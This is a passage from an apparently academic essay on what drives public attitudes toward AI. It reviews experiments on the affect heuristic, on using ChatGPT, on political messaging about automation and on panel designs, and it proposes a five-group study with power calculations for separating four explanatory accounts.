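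| Feeling | Nothing else changes, unless she also likes AI more | She likes AI less, so all her answers change, including how much benefit she expects | All her answers change | Nothing else changes |
| Justification | Nothing else changes | She still opposes licenses | Nothing else changes | Her beliefs change to match |

These four are pure versions, and all could be partly true of the same person. Each existing experiment tests only one or two cells of the table.

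### Judging risk by liking

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked why people who think a technology is more beneficial usually think it is less risky. This is puzzling because useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Risk and benefit should therefore, if anything, rise together across technologies.

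In their first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some had about five seconds per rating, which should have made them rely more on feelings, and the others had as long as they liked. For the average item, the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 among those with limited time and −0.12 among the rest.

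The second study comes closer to testing the four accounts. American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. After reading a text that described nuclear power's good safety record but did not discuss its benefits, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of its benefit almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two well-powered studies, again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit.

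However, responses varied a lot around the averages. The texts changed the intended judgment in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as the feeling account implies in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Finucane and colleagues also didn't measure feelings in this study. A student could have reasoned, without any feeling, that a safer power source is more useful because a country can build more of it.

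If the feeling account is even partly right, answers to separate questions about AI's risks and benefits partly reflect how much people like AI. In a regression, some of the influence of that feeling would then appear as an effect of beliefs. This is another reason to measure how much people like AI, preferably before asking what they believe about it.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effects of experience with AI. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts, three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

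The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to say that its benefits exceed its drawbacks. It was also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. A short experience therefore changed both beliefs and a policy view, as it should if the experience account is right. Techno-optimism should then rise too, but Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask about technology in general.

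The change in perceived threat fits the feeling account, since using ChatGPT for a task like polishing an email teaches people little about whether AI threatens humanity. But people may instead have seen ChatGPT's limits and concluded that something so ordinary couldn't be very dangerous. Most users rated it as useful, which is compatible with this explanation because a useful tool can still seem too weak to threaten anyone. The ChatGPT group was no less worried about losing their jobs to technology, which counts slightly against the feeling account. However, few people in either group had that worry, so it could hardly have fallen much.

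One side result suggests that general attitudes can follow from specific ones. People in the ChatGPT group were more supportive of government help with jobs and training, and then placed themselves further to the left politically. Half an hour with a chatbot is unlikely to have changed their ideology. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they did this to be consistent with the policy answers they had just given. If techno-optimism questions come after questions on AI policy, people could adjust their answers in the same way. Policy views would then be shaping reported techno-optimism, as in the justification account.

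### Statements by an imaginary politician

The largest of these experiments is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. A random 3,304 people read no statement. The others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about automation and AI:

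- The optimistic one forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic one forecast fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and could give up to two reasons. They also chose which, if any, of three petitions they would sign, each matching one of the three statements. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

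| Change compared with no statement, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

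The pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention is too large to be due to chance, but the optimistic statement's effect is less certain. The optimistic statement changed demand by −5.7 points in the US, −2.4 in Germany and +0.4 in Italy, and only the American figure is clearly different from zero. In a simpler test of the three countries together, without control variables, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

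Comparing the optimistic and pessimistic groups with each other is more informative than comparing either with people who read nothing, because just reading about AI may make people want something done about it. The two groups differed by 9.3 points in support for intervention in general, but barely at all in support for constraints on big technology companies, which included stronger regulation of AI. Among people who passed an attention check, the optimistic statement raised support for these constraints by 2.4 points and the pessimistic one by 2.5. Which forecast people read seems to have affected whether they wanted politicians to act, but not whether they chose this kind of action. However, taxing firms that use robots was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

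The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs, because each statement combined a forecast with a promise. Someone who read the pessimistic statement may have wanted intervention because she now expected job losses, or because protecting workers sounded like a good idea even if no jobs were lost. The question about intervention is also ambiguous, since promoting AI is a kind of intervention. To separate their effects, researchers could give some people only the forecast and others only the promise.

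#### Prior beliefs and petitions

Before showing the statements, Battiston and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how automation and AI affect jobs. A language model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic, and most of the rest as "don't know". The statements mainly changed the views of people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists.

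This counts against a strong version of the justification account, in which people defend a position they already hold and dismiss arguments against it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people already worried about jobs have little room to become more worried.

The petitions show that a change in opinion doesn't always lead to action. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but not noticeably more willing to sign anything. The optimistic statement didn't win signatures for the optimistic petition either. Only about 3% of the sample eventually signed a petition on Change.org. Of those signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read.

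A couple of months later, 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey, and the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy views. With roughly 750 people per group, the survey would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but could easily have missed an effect half as large. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also came between the surveys. The effect may have faded because a stable disposition pulled people's beliefs back to where they had been, or because people forget most of what they read in surveys.

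Battiston and colleagues asked about feelings toward technology, but only at the end of the first survey. The statements may already have changed those feelings, so the answers can't be used to measure people's initial disposition. Asking the same question before and after would have tested the disposition and experience accounts together.

### When beliefs change and policy views don't

Haslberger and colleagues describe a series of studies by Zhang (2022) in which information about the risks of automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. The justification account predicts this result, but another possible explanation is that people accepted the new facts without knowing which policy would help.

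Other experiments may have found an effect because they asked about different policies. Haslberger and colleagues also describe a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022), in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating the people it harms. *What If You See It?* (2025), by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, found a similar split. According to Battiston and colleagues, workers in that experiment watched videos of language models doing their occupation's most frequent core task. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution.

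The videos are a better test of beliefs than the politician's statements, since a video can show what AI can do without promising any policy. But the videos could still have worked through fear. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Watching AI do their work probably upsets people with that worry as well as informing them. Researchers could check for this by asking viewers about AI's effects on something unrelated to their jobs, such as medical research. If the videos also made viewers less hopeful about that, a general feeling would be the more likely cause.

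Pictures can change feelings while adding few facts, so they can help test whether feelings cause policy views. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in a nationally representative online survey about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from movies made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that feelings cause policy views. But most people have seen menacing movie robots many times, so one more picture may not have changed how they felt.

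The justification account may become more accurate as AI becomes a party issue, because people can only adopt their party's position once it has one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared surveys from 2024 and 2025 and found that perceptions of AI were less polarized than those of science or climate science. But by autumn 2026, AP-NORC's poll showed a clear party gap on the pace of AI. An experiment from 2024 could therefore underestimate how much people now fit their beliefs to their politics.

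### Following the same people through an AI event

A panel can show how views shift as AI itself changes, whereas an experiment with a text measures the short-term effect of reading it. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla rate the risk from AI at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and their support for a slowdown at 3, 5 and 7. Across the three people, each extra point of perceived risk goes with two-thirds of a point more support.

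Then an AI system causes a serious accident. Only Ada hears about it, and her risk rating rises from 2 to 5. If perceived risk affects policy views as strongly as the comparison suggests, her support for a slowdown should rise from 3 to 5. If her support stays at 3, the original pattern probably came from lasting differences between the three people, such as their dispositions or party loyalties.

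Researchers separate changes within people from lasting differences between them by subtracting each person's average from her answers in every round. With three or more rounds, they can also see what changes first. If Ada's support for a slowdown rises in one round and her perceived risk rises only in the next, the justification account looks more plausible. If her techno-optimism falls after her perceived risk has risen, the experience account looks more plausible. The order is visible only if the rounds are close enough together, because opinions that adjust within days will seem to change simultaneously in a yearly survey.

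A panel can't rule out other causes that change at the same time. The accident might make Ada dislike AI as well as think it risky, and the feeling could be responsible for her new policy view. Measuring change also requires better scales than measuring differences between people. If a scale has a reliability of 0.80 in both rounds and its scores correlate at 0.64 between them, the reliability of the change scores is only

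(0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44.

More than half of the apparent change would then be random error.

No panel from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured techno-optimism, AI beliefs and policy views together. The closest thing to a continuous record is a daily survey of American adults described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024). By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates of support for developing AI from 8,551 respondents, or about 11 people per estimate. A researcher could combine several weeks of answers before and after an event to see whether average support changed, but the averages wouldn't show which people changed their minds.

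### A design that could separate the four accounts

A feasible study would combine a panel with an experiment. In the first round, participants would answer questions about technology's effects on society, how much they like AI, what they believe about its risks and benefits, and which specific AI policies they support. Two weeks later, the researchers would randomly assign the participants to five groups.

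| Group | What people see | What it should change first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The history of vaccines, clean water and electric light, with no mention of AI | Techno-optimism | 3,200 |
| Belief | Worrying results from AI safety tests, with nothing about benefits or policy | Perceived risk | 1,600 |
| Feeling | AI products beside unpleasant pictures, with no facts | Liking for AI | 1,600 |
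| Stance | Which politicians support or oppose each policy, with no reasons | Policy views | 1,600 |
| Comparison | A text about gardening | Nothing | 3,200 |

Everyone then answers all the questions again, immediately and a month later. The results support the disposition account if the history of vaccines makes AI seem safer and reduces support for restricting it. They support the experience account if the safety tests lower techno-optimism but the unpleasant pictures don't. If the pictures change beliefs about risk, or the safety tests make people expect fewer benefits, feelings are probably involved. If people change their beliefs about AI to fit their party's position after learning it, they are justifying a stance.

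Changing techno-optimism is the hardest part. In the earlier hypothetical survey, techno-optimism correlated −0.25 with support for regulation. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, a text that raised techno-optimism by 0.2 standard deviations would lower support by only 0.05. Suppose people's answers in the first round correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, and the researchers adjust for this. An 80% chance of detecting the difference then requires

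2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − 0.7²) / 0.05² ≈ 3,200

people in each of the two groups compared. Material about AI itself should have larger effects, so the other groups can be smaller. The total of 11,200 is slightly below the size of Battiston and colleagues' sample, though only about a quarter of their respondents took part in the follow-up. A new study would have to pay people well enough to return.

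A disposition is also, by definition, hard to change with a single text. The vaccine history might change people's answers for ten minutes without affecting the underlying tendency, so a null result wouldn't refute the disposition account. The last round should therefore include a description of an invented AI application, like Hepler and Albarracín's imaginary microwave oven. Nobody's techno-optimism in the first round could have come from beliefs about an application they had never heard of. If it still predicts how risky the application seems to people who liked AI equally at the start, that would be good evidence that dispositions shape beliefs about AI.
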